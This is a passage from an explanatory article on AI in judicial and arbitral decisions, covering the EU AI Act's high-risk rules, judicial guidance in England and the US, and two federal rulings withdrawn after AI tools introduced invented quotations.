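An AI tribunal could also protect the student by instantly doing the arithmetic of false positive rates and base rates, which many people get wrong. But it needs the figures, and she doesn't have them. The tribunal should therefore give a score no weight until the party relying on it supplies the error rate on similar material. The draft Rule 707 would require roughly this in American federal courts, but it would not bind arbitrators or universities.

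### What the rules require of judges

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it helps a court to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, or when it is used in a similar way in arbitration and other alternatives to court. Software that transcribes hearings or removes names from judgments is not included. The Act's preamble says that the final decision must remain a human one. Providers of high-risk systems will have to test them, keep logs and design them so that people can oversee them. These duties were postponed in 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. They may not apply to Estonia's payment orders, because the Act does not treat software as AI if it only applies fixed rules written by people.

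Guidance already in force mostly asks judges to take responsibility for their use of AI. Guidance issued in England and Wales in October 2025 makes judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name and advises against using public chatbots for legal analysis. Interim guidance for American federal courts, from July 2025, warns judges not to delegate decisions to AI and tells them to verify its output.

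That same month, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations and other errors. They later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. The courts missed the errors before publishing the rulings, and lawyers for the parties found them by checking the rulings against the sources. A litigant without a lawyer would have had to do that checking herself.
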